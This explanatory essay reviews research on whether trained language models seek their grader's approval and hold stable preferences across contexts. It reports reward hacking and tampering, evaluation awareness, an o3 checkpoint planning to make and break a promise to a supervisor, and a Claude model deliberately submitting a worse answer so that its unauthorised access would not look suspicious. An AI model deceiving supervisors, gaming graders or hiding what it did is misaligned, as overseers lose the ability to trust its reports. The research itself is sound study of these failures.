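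Next the researchers trained models to prefer some answers to others. In the standard dataset, the preferred and rejected answers took very similar positions. The models' stances usually changed less at this stage, although one training method raised support on climate change by 0.27. When the researchers built pairs of answers that took different positions, this stage could reshape the models' stances, and three training algorithms produced different results from the same pairs.

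This fits the two-input robot. A reward that scores supportive and neutral answers alike doesn't push the model toward either, so the model largely keeps its earlier stance. But the study measured what models wrote when asked for an opinion, and a model's stance on immigration in a chat may have little influence on what it does during a task.

### What convergence would look like

If the training objective has the most influence on a model's values, models that share a reward should end up with the same values even when their starting weights and data differ. To test this, researchers would have to compare the models in situations where the candidate values lead to different choices, such as when the coin is halfway along the level.

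One result does point towards convergence. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice with several schedules for the size of its updates, hoping that one would teach it the advice without making it broadly misaligned, but none did. Some runs seemed better behaved than others despite having learned the advice at least as well, but each time the gap shrank as the researchers asked more questions. The schedule made little difference, but every run began from the same model and used the same data.

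The model's starting point and the training data both affected which questions it answered badly after harmful training. A model was somewhat more likely to answer a question badly after this training if it had done so before post-training, with an average correlation of about 0.3 on the larger question sets. The models' activations on a question before the harmful training predicted between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in how well they answered it afterwards. Different harmful datasets also worsened the answers to different questions.

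These experiments don't strictly hold the reward fixed, because in imitation the example answers are the target. A cleaner experiment would use one grader to train several models pretrained on different text, giving each a different mix of tasks. It would also need a second group of models trained with another grader. If both groups ended up with the same values, the likely cause would be something they shared, such as the network design, rather than the reward.

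A further comparison would vary how often going for the coin and running to the right earn different rewards in training. Suppose models with different starting points all learned to pursue the coin, but only if some training levels had put it in an unusual place. The reward would then determine the goal only in combination with data that separates the two values.

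## Evidence on whether trained models pursue the grader's approval

A model that wants to help its users and a model that wants its grader's approval will write the same code whenever the grader rewards helpful code. As with the CoinRun agents, good performance in training doesn't show which motive a model has. To learn more, researchers have to test the model in cases where pleasing the grader conflicts with helping the user, or look for signs of the motive in what the model writes and computes before it answers.

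### Gaming, tampering and wanting reward

People use "reward hacking" for three things that need separate evidence. Specification gaming means getting a high score through an unintended solution. For example, a model asked to write a sorting function may store the tests' expected answers instead of sorting. Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward, such as overwriting the scoring function so that it always returns the maximum. Wanting reward is a motive, and a model could have it without ever gaming or tampering if honest work already earned full marks.

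A program can also game its task without any idea of reward. In 2016 OpenAI described one that played a boat-racing game by looping and crashing into targets for points, and never finished the race. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) excludes such cases from reward-seeking, which it defines as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The study is a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

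Turner similarly distinguishes gaming a specification, as when a model hardcodes a test, from preferring the reward to the finished task. He says his claim that trained agents do not pursue reward concerned the second. He was responding to some readers who took the fact that language models often game specifications as a refutation of that claim.

An early experiment on tampering gives limited evidence that trained models don't pursue reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and others at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, starting with flattery. They then gave the models a chance to edit the code that computed their own reward, and the models did so in well under 1 per cent of trials. But these models were much weaker than current ones, and a model that pursues reward might still leave its reward function alone, for example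 if it predicts that somebody would notice the change.

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is ambiguous evidence of whether it pursues the grader's approval. Turner points out that if a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", several explanations are possible. The model may use "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or it may be imitating the reward-obsessed AIs it has read about. It may want a high score as a means to something else, or it may want the reward itself. A model can also act on a belief about its grader without writing the belief down.

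*Principled interpretability of reward hacking* describes a method that reruns a model from different points in the same task, so it doesn't depend on the model's stated reasons. The researchers found that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, was more likely to cheat after it had chosen to look at the environment's source code early on. They also offered a hint with a points penalty, as a legitimate alternative to cheating, and varied the penalty to learn more about how the model decides.

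### Models that reason about graders

Much of the evidence on written reasoning comes from one stretch of o3's training, when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities before any safety training. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) examined checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from this stretch. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that is outside the scenario the task describes.

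On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose on capability tests. It depended on the stakes. In one test, reasoning about being in an evaluation grew over the course of training when the researchers told the model that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, but didn't grow significantly when they said that a score below the threshold would. In another test, metagaming became more common while the reasoning's total length stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise.

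More reasoning about graders did not reliably make the model behave worse. On a test that tempts a model to falsify its survey answers, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended close to where it started. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training environments.

Safety training had mixed effects. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent between the late checkpoint and the released model. On a test about falsifying logs, it fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had acquired better motives on the log test or had stopped writing about its graders.

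The transcripts are also hard to interpret. According to a comment on the study, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, the model often talked itself into believing that the developers wanted the misaligned action. The essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* re-examines the published transcripts and questions whether they show metagaming at all.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a test in which the user asks for an even number, but a hint in the prompt indicates that an odd one earns the reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. It did so even when the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a notoriously unreadable programming language. It still sometimes followed the hint when the instructions called this misaligned or warned that people would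 review its reasoning. In some of those cases, it concluded that the warning was a bluff.

In the comments, one reader argued that only a model close to the classic reward-seeker would cheat so openly, since a schemer or an influence-seeker would avoid revealing its intentions. One of the researchers replied that nobody could tell which kind of model this was, because training had not yet penalized open cheating, so even a schemer might have learned to pursue reward and seldom think about its further goal.

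Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, add evidence from the models' internal activations. Højmark and colleagues report that, according to the card for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor reading the model's activations detected signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that the activations distinguished environments that were easier to hack from harder ones, and that this distinction grew over training. When the researchers steered the activations against the model's representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

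The steering result is the most informative of these because it indicates that Fable 5 was using the representation and earned reward by doing so. It doesn't establish the motive, since a model that wanted to help people could also use an estimate of what its grader checks. The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes something closer to a wish to look good. After gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

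Models sometimes also try to find out how they are graded. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Højmark and colleagues report that the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. The simplest version changes which coding style the model believes the grader prefers. In Python, a list can be built in one line with a comprehension or step by step with a for-loop. Both work, so a model has little reason to switch unless somebody prefers one of them.

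The researchers first describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to comprehensions, while OpenAI's leadership wants for-loops. A language model turns each side of this description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The researchers then train a copy of the model under study on all of the documents, the same way it learned from text in pretraining. The documents describe what each party prefers but don't show a model obeying either one, because the copy could otherwise imitate that behavior. The researchers train a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards for-loops and the leadership wants comprehensions.

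Both copies then do the same coding tasks, and the prompts mention nobody's preferences. Let $R_1$ be the share of answers with comprehensions from the copy that believes the grader rewards them, and $R_2$ the share from the other copy. The measure is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive gap means the model's behaviour followed the grader, and a negative gap means it followed the leadership. A model with a fixed preference for comprehensions uses them equally often in both copies, so its gap is zero. Taking the logarithm of the odds gives more weight to changes near 0 or 100 per cent, so a rise from 98 to 99 per cent counts for about as much as a rise from 50 to 67 per cent.

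The second party is meant to fix a problem that ruined an earlier version of the test. A model that learns only that the grader rewards comprehensions may conclude that users like them too and write them for the users' sake. In one case, the researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse European law and switched to comprehensions. Documents stating that the other party wants the opposite should prevent this inference.

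Telling the model about the preferences in the prompt would take far fewer resources, but the model may treat an explicit conflict as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. When the researchers put the conflict in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 percentage points in one comparison and 40 in another. After they added a one-line prefix that hinted at a hidden task, the figures fell to −9 and −5.

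In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and others had already used documents to teach a model what reward models prefer, and the model then behaved accordingly. Højmark and colleagues added the opposing party and the mirrored copy.

### Trying the method on known cases

To test the method on cases with a known answer, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users, and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users didn't than when users preferred them and the grader didn't.

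The results for the version trained to please users were less clear. On three other tests it still leaned slightly towards the grader, though less than the original gpt-oss-120b had. Training had therefore moved it towards users on every test, but on these three not far enough for it to favour them. This makes the method more trustworthy for comparing a model before and after training than for deciding which party a model favours overall. One set of documents might also be more believable than another, which would bias a single reading but not explain a change between checkpoints.

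### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the same stretch of o3's training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which served as a control. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour over each other party grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

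The results behind this average varied widely between tests. On short Python tasks, the grader's advantage clearly grew in every comparison. On coding tasks that came with an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that its advantage over users had grown was 0.17. On longer programming exercises, the estimated probabilities of growth ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the three comparisons.

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. To finish the task in this test, the model needs a tool for editing files. It can get permission to use the tool only by promising its supervisor never to use it. One copy learned from documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost and the leadership demands honesty, while the mirrored copy learned the reverse. They broke the promise this often:

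| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants tasks finished | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 87% | 9% | 1.90 − (−2.31) ≈ 4.2 |
| Early | 40% | 24% | −0.41 − (−1.15) ≈ 0.75 |

Swapping the two parties' preferences multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. A model that followed its developers would have broken the promise more often in the second column of results than in the first.

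In one transcript, the late model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It considered whether the grader would pass an honest refusal, concluded that the unit tests would fail, and planned to make the promise and then break it, which it called "explicit deception". The researchers chose the transcript because it was striking, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

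The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing hardly changed its behaviour. Nearly all of the gap came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty. One would expect this if the model already assumed that its grader checked only whether the tests passed. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its starting level, probably because both discussed honesty at length. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap than the early one on a second test, which tempted the model to falsify a regulatory report.

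### Other explanations for the rise

The later checkpoints may simply have used what they had read more. On ten of the tests, the researchers compared samples with similar amounts of reasoning. Among the fifth of samples with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1 per cent at the early checkpoint to 11 per cent at the late one. When the researchers counted only samples that recalled the claims correctly, the gap still grew. But on those ten tests, this filter kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's samples, so the comparison depends on very few samples.

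The filter also has a weakness. It keeps a sample if the model correctly recalls either party's preference, and on the four tests the researchers checked, the model's reasoning hardly ever mentioned any party but the grader. A model that remembered only that the grader rewards comprehensions might still guess that everybody wants them, which the opposing party was meant to rule out. The models did recall both preferences when asked directly, and in the transcript about the broken promise the model weighed both. But in the style tests, part of the rise may reflect how easily the models recalled facts about graders. That could itself be part of reward-seeking, but it is not the same as considering both preferences and choosing the grader's over the developer's.

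A bigger problem is that a less resource-intensive method, stating the conflict in the prompt, gave a different result. Both checkpoints favoured the grader, but the late one did not do so consistently more than the early one. When the conflict was in the user's message, the grader's advantage over the leadership fell from 50 percentage points at the early checkpoint to 48 at the late one, while its advantage over users rose from 56 to 69. When the conflict was in higher-priority instructions, both gaps were larger at the early checkpoint.

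Højmark and colleagues blame metagaming, which became more common over training and makes behaviour on an obvious test hard to interpret. They also found that the late checkpoint was worse at following instructions in general, which would weaken its response to anything in the prompt. Both points are reasonable, and the GPT-5.5 results show how unstable the prompt-based method is. But they trust the documents partly because the results matched what they had expected reinforcement learning to produce. Another kind of evidence, such as steering the activations of both checkpoints, would strengthen the case.

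The o3 result also comes from a single training run, and each reported rate comes from one trained copy. In a check on a smaller model, using an earlier version of the method, five repeats differed by only 4 to 6 percentage points. But any two of those repeats shared more than 80 per cent of their documents, so fully independent repeats would probably differ more.

### Models trained to cheat

If the method measures reward-seeking, it should give high readings for models that have learned to cheat for reward. Redwood Research supplied two such models, one based on gpt-oss-120b and one based on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Redwood had rewarded both for passing unit tests without checking how they passed, and both had learned to edit the test files.

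On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood had already noticed that its gpt-oss model learned to seek reward faster and wrote about it more openly. The documents contained nothing about editing test files, so the models had learned something broader than that one trick. Other researchers have also found that training on cheating has wider effects.

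The difference between the two models suggests that 86 may not be typical. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, after learning to cheat, gpt-oss models cheat on new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models do. The same kind of reward may produce strong reward-seeking in one family of models and little in another, depending on what each had learned before.

### Seeking approval in some contexts

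Højmark and colleagues stress that reward-seeking can depend on context. A model might base its behavior on what pleases users in ordinary chat, and reason about graders only in coding tasks that resemble its training. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs rather than of the model as a whole. They chose coding because they expected reward-seeking to be strongest there, since developers train models heavily on code and coding tasks often contain clear signs of what a grader will check.

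On this understanding, the o3 results are compatible with the view that training builds many values. Rewards for passing tests could have built a concern for the grader that is one influence among several and is active where tests seem likely. The differences in results between the 14 tests fit that account, but they also fit a simpler one, in which the model failed to recall the documents in some settings. The researchers say they don't know which is right. Most of the tests were short programming tasks, so it is unclear whether a model would keep serving its grader through weeks of work on a project where the grading was remote or uncertain.

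The method also doesn't show whether a model seeks high scores for their own sake or as a means to something else. A model that cared about its users and expected low scores to change its values would side with the grader for the users' sake. It would show the same gap as a model that cared only about its score, although the two would behave differently once nobody could retrain them.

### Turner's two predictions

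Turner expects that ordinary reinforcement learning will not turn a model into a reward optimizer on its own, and he has set out what would prove him wrong. His first prediction fails if a credible published result shows a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

1. Given a clear choice between more reward with the task undone and the task done with no more reward, it takes the reward more than 70 per cent of the time across diverse tasks.
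2. This behaviour came from standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or examples of a model doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task doesn't count.

The o3 result comes closest to meeting the second condition. OpenAI was training the model to be more capable, nobody told it to maximise reward, and the documents described preferences without showing a model acting on them. The growth between checkpoints also suggests that the training run was responsible, although this is evidence from only one run.

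The result doesn't meet the first condition. In the 87 per cent of runs where the late model broke its promise, it finished the task and expected a reward, so it never had to choose between the two. The mirrored version is more relevant. The model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and in 91 per cent of runs it kept its promise and left the task undone. But the early checkpoint kept its promise in 76 per cent of runs under the same belief and in 60 per cent under the opposite belief, which means that much of this honesty had little to do with the grader. The style tests don't help, because the model could complete the task in either style. The odd-number test is a better test of that choice, but it is a single artificial task.

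The third condition is clearly not met. The late model deceived its supervisor to satisfy the grader, but it did not try to deceive the grader or alter the score. On some of the researchers' other tests, the o3 checkpoints searched for grading scripts or answer keys in roughly a quarter to a third of samples, but reading a grading script doesn't change the reward it gives.

This condition is stricter than Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, which requires only the choice described in the first condition. A model might reliably prefer its grader's approval to finishing the task, yet never tamper with the reward function because pleasing the grader was easier. Such a model would meet the definition but would not contradict his prediction.

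Turner's second prediction, about where the behaviour comes from, fails only if the first prediction fails and researchers also rule out that the model is imitating descriptions of misaligned AI in its training text. They could do so by repeating the result in a model whose pretraining text contained nothing about AI, showing that the result persists after removing stereotypes about badly behaved AI, or tracing it to reinforcement learning alone. The o3 study did none of these, and o3's training text included a great deal about AI. The first test would give the clearest evidence, but a model trained without text about AI might take much longer to develop the concept of a grader, which it would need in order to seek a grader's approval.

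## Evidence on whether a model's preferences hold across contexts

To show that the cleaning robot's values depended on the room, an observer had to offer it the same two jobs in the kitchen and in the hallway. Researchers can similarly ask a language model to choose between the same two outcomes in different settings. They first need to measure its preferences in a single setting.

### One scale for 500 outcomes

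The best evidence that a language model has a single set of values comes from forced choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs of outcomes and required them to answer A or B to say which they preferred. The outcomes came from a list of 500, which included "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked A would be scored as indifferent.

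Models don't always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers therefore used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, one divides the gap between their means by their combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

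The model should choose $x$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Suppose receiving a horse has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and receiving a kayak has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The denominator of $z$ is $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64} = 1$, so the model should choose the horse with probability $\Phi(1)$, or about 84 per cent. If the kayak's mean were 0.5, that probability would drop to about 69 per cent.

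The same two numbers for the kayak must also predict how it compares with poverty relief, a job at McDonald's and everything else on the list. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so a good fit is not guaranteed. Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on choices they had not used for fitting and found that the predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected if choices were random.

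Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. A simple formula applied to these models' activations predicted the utilities almost as well as fitting them directly to the choices. This makes it less likely that the utility scale is only a convenient summary of unrelated answers.

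Different models' utilities also grew more alike as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suggest this is because developers pretrain on overlapping text. If so, much of what these models prefer comes from shared data rather than the rewards each developer chose. But developers also tend to reward similar behaviour, such as being helpful and refusing dangerous requests, and the study did not separate the two influences.

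Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have wanted. To find exchange rates between lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving $N$ people from country $X$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

If $a$ is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and $b$ is 2.3 higher for Japan, then saving one Japanese person has the same utility as saving about ten Americans, since $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. The researchers found roughly this ratio in GPT-4o, though they note that the model may deny the preference when asked directly.

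Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the questions affected the results. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typos, rephrased the instructions and replaced the labels A and B. They also put the questions after long, unrelated logs from software projects. The utilities hardly changed in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

These checks all kept the purpose of the choice the same, which is like testing the robot with two shards only in the kitchen, where one scale fits all its choices. To find out whether a model's scale holds elsewhere, researchers have to compare its choices across contexts.

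### The same choices in five writing tasks

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, made this comparison by having models make forced choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. They named the task in one line before the options, and in another line after the options they told the model to reason within that task before answering. In a fifth, neutral condition, the model got only the question. Five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

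In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has better vibes and which has a higher life expectancy. For each model and question, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts. They found a statistically significant difference in 37 per cent of the tests.

To check whether any change to the prompt would have had the same effect, they repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B with reworded questions, and again with different temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words). Changing the context produced significant differences in 22 of 60 tests, compared with 3 of 30 for rewording and 8 of 150 for temperature. About 5 per cent of tests at this threshold would show a significant difference by chance, so chance can explain the temperature results. Rewording had little effect beyond chance,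 if any.

But context also changed answers to factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about life expectancy differed in 6 of the 10 pairs of contexts. Across all the models, context changed 31 per cent of the results on the two factual questions (the other asked which country is more democratic) and 40 per cent on the four questions of taste. Something in these tasks evidently changes a model's answers even where its values should be irrelevant.

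The other experiment used 50 outcomes similar to those in *Utility Engineering*, including deaths averted in seven regions of the world, sums of money, animals saved and threats to the AI itself. The broad order hardly changed between contexts. For example, a model that ranks curing Alzheimer's disease above nuclear war in a school essay also does so on Reddit. The rankings from two contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

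Outcomes of similar utility changed places in the ranking more often. About 61 per cent of outcomes moved significantly between at least two contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of the seven regions when writing a school essay, for two when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts. A correlation of 0.96 over the whole list can hide such changes, because it comes mostly from outcomes that are far apart in utility.

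Trhlik and colleagues also found that context changed the rankings of more capable models significantly more often, in 33 per cent of comparisons for Claude and only 12 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. But the average outcome moved about as far in both models, 2.6 places in Claude and 2.7 in Llama. The most likely reason for the gap is that Claude answers more consistently within each context, which makes a change of the same size easier to detect. So the result doesn't show that values become more dependent on context as models improve.

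### What a shift of 2.47 means

Trhlik and colleagues also compared how much weight a model gives one outcome relative to another. In each of the five contexts, they set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by the other's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest.

Suppose the cleaning robot values removing a piece of trash at 2 units of charge in the kitchen and 4.94 units in the hallway. If someone offers it 3 units of charge to leave one piece on the floor, it accepts in the kitchen and refuses in the hallway. In both rooms, it would still prefer clean floors to dirty ones and a full battery to an empty one. An agent can therefore keep a stable ranking of outcomes while making very different trade-offs between them, and most real decisions involve trade-offs.

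The figure compares utilities, not numbers of lives. If utility grows with the logarithm of the number of lives saved, as Mazeika and colleagues found, a modest change in utility can mean a large change in the number. In the example with Japan and the United States, raising the gap from 2.3 to 3 would raise the exchange rate from 10 lives to 20. A ratio can also become enormous just because the utility in the denominator is close to zero, so the most extreme shifts in the study, some above 100, are not very informative.

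Even the median includes some noise, because the largest of five imprecise estimates will exceed the smallest even if the context has no effect. If each ratio were typically off by 10 per cent, noise alone would produce a factor of about 1.3. To produce a factor of 2.47, each ratio would have to be off by a factor of about 1.5. Errors that large seem unlikely for most pairs, since each utility is estimated from nearly a thousand choices per context. But the researchers tested rewording and temperature only in the country experiment, so nobody has measured how much the exchange rates would vary without a change of context.

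A more basic problem is that the models may not have been expressing their own preferences. Someone writing a video script for a client may pick the country that the client's viewers would find coolest. Trhlik and colleagues never told a model to play a different person, but the video script task required it to write in the voice of the user who would deliver the script, which is close to role play. They accept that they can't tell a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. A model would show large shifts between contexts even if its only goal was to give each audience what it wanted.

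### Ladders of better and worse options

Researchers can also test a set of preferences by improving one of the options. If a model prefers a working generator to a holiday, it should also prefer an excellent generator to the same holiday. Ajayi and colleagues used this principle to build 100 ladders, each with seven versions of an outcome ordered from least attractive (T1) to most attractive (T7). The middle version is a statement from *Utility Engineering*. They kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5's judgments matched its order.

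Each version then competed with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times against each. This gives a curve of seven win rates for every ladder and every competing outcome, or 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if it never falls:

$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_7$$

For example, a curve that rises from 0.10 to 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 passes. If the fifth number were 0.48, the curve would fail, because the model would have chosen T5 slightly less often than T4 against the same competitor.

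On average, the 16 model configurations passed about 60 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on did best, at 80.1 per cent. Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning before answering helped more than model size did. The table also gives the share of curves with a statistically significant trend, which is an easier test to pass.

| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Significant trend, reasoning off | Significant trend, reasoning on |
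|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

The smallest model with reasoning on passed more often than the largest model with reasoning off. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply emerge with scale, contrary to *Utility Engineering*. They add that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

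### How much of the failure is noise?

The test is so strict that a perfectly coherent model could often fail it. Suppose a model's true win rates match the passing curve above, and the researchers estimate each from 20 independent choices. The true rate rises from 0.50 at T4 to 0.65 at T5, but the estimate for T5 will still be lower than the estimate for T4 about 13 per cent of the time. The model fails if there is a fall at any of the six steps from one estimate to the next. The chance that all seven estimates come out in order is about 40 per cent, which is close to the score of GPT-5.4 Standard without reasoning.

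This calculation overstates the problem for the actual study. Ajayi and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of zero, where a model nearly always repeats its most probable answer, and they report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. Asking a question ten times therefore gives little more information than asking it once, and random sampling can't explain most of the failures.

Arbitrary details of the prompt could still explain many of these failures. When two options are nearly tied, a model may pick whichever comes first. T4 might win in both orders and T5 in only one, giving win rates of 1 and 0.5, which fails the test. Repeating the same question won't average this out, but asking it in twenty different wordings might.

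The strict test can also be too generous, because a model that always chose the ladder's outcome, however bad the version, would pass with a win rate of 1 at every step. Claude Opus 4.6 had unusually flat curves. With reasoning on, it had the highest pass rate of any configuration but the smallest share of curves with a significant trend, at 58 per cent. The table shows a similar pattern for GPT-5.4, where reasoning raised the pass rate and lowered the share with a trend. Reasoning may have raised pass rates partly by making the models' answers more extreme. It probably did more than that, because the curves also came closer to a steadily rising or falling line.

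Ajayi and colleagues also argue that the failures were not just noise, because they were concentrated in certain subjects. Without reasoning, models passed 68 per cent of the time on life and species but only 38 per cent on personal freedom. The researchers say that imprecision alone would have spread the failures evenly. But imprecision affects near-ties more than clear choices, and some subjects may contain more near-ties. The comparison also uses only four ladders for life and species and three for personal freedom.

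Some failures may reflect gaps in the model's preferences rather than incoherence. An agent with such a gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, may choose differently on different occasions even if one option has improved slightly. If the experimenter forces a choice each time, that option's win rate may fall as it improves. Philosophers who defend such gaps against the coherence theorems would not call this pattern irrational. But it does count against the claim Ajayi and colleagues set out to test, that one utility function represents the model's choices.

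The researchers' most convincing evidence doesn't depend on the strict test. When the models chose directly between two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time. But their preference for the better generator didn't reliably carry over when the alternative was a holiday. The models therefore clearly favour better versions, but their preferences are rather loosely consistent across comparisons, and the study can't measure exactly how loosely.

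### Choosing an outcome and working for it

Even a stable preference may not affect a model's behaviour outside the questions used to measure it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had said they preferred. The researchers first fitted utilities to seven models' choices about policies and about saving people or animals. These utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices.

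The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged the two entries without knowing which outcome was attached to each.

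The models' entries for outcomes they preferred won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, so there was no sign that the models tried harder for those outcomes. A larger gap in utility made no difference, and the prospect of saving 1,000 people didn't produce better work than a competition with no stated benefit. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either.

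The quality of the work could change for other reasons:

| What the researchers compared | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to try hard against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" as a description of the writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The appeal to try hard matters most for interpreting the result because it shows that the models weren't already doing their best and that the judges could detect an improvement. Part of that improvement was length, as reports on technical failures grew by about 66 words. But the entries also scored better on features such as depth of argument and fluency.

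Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences are not desires of the kind that motivate animals. This goes slightly beyond the evidence. An assistant trained to write well for everybody might work equally hard whatever the prize, even if it preferred some prizes to others, just as a good surgeon doesn't operate more carefully on patients she likes. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed. The study does refute the assumption that an outcome's place on a fitted scale predicts how hard a model will work for it.

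The fitted scale may predict a model's action better when the action is itself a choice between the outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and others in which models' preferences predicted the donations they recommended and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) reports a similar link in one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. When the model could keep an assigned goal only by doing something harmful, its one-word choice between keeping the goal and avoiding the harm predicted almost perfectly which action it then took with a software tool.

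Jaipersaud and Creager also placed the conflicts inside fictional stories. The stories made the model more likely to refuse the harmful action, but largely preserved the order of the conflicts when ranked by how likely it was to do harm. Suppose the model's leanings towards harm in three conflicts are 2, 0.5 and −1, where a positive number means that it usually does harm. If the story subtracts 1 from each, they become 1, −0.5 and −2, so the model now usually refuses in the middle case but the order is the same. Context can thus change what a model does without changing how it ranks what is at stake.

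### Three explanations for the variation

A model's choices could vary between contexts because of noise, because it applies one value to different facts, or because it has different values in different contexts. Only the last explanation would support the view that training builds values tied to particular situations.

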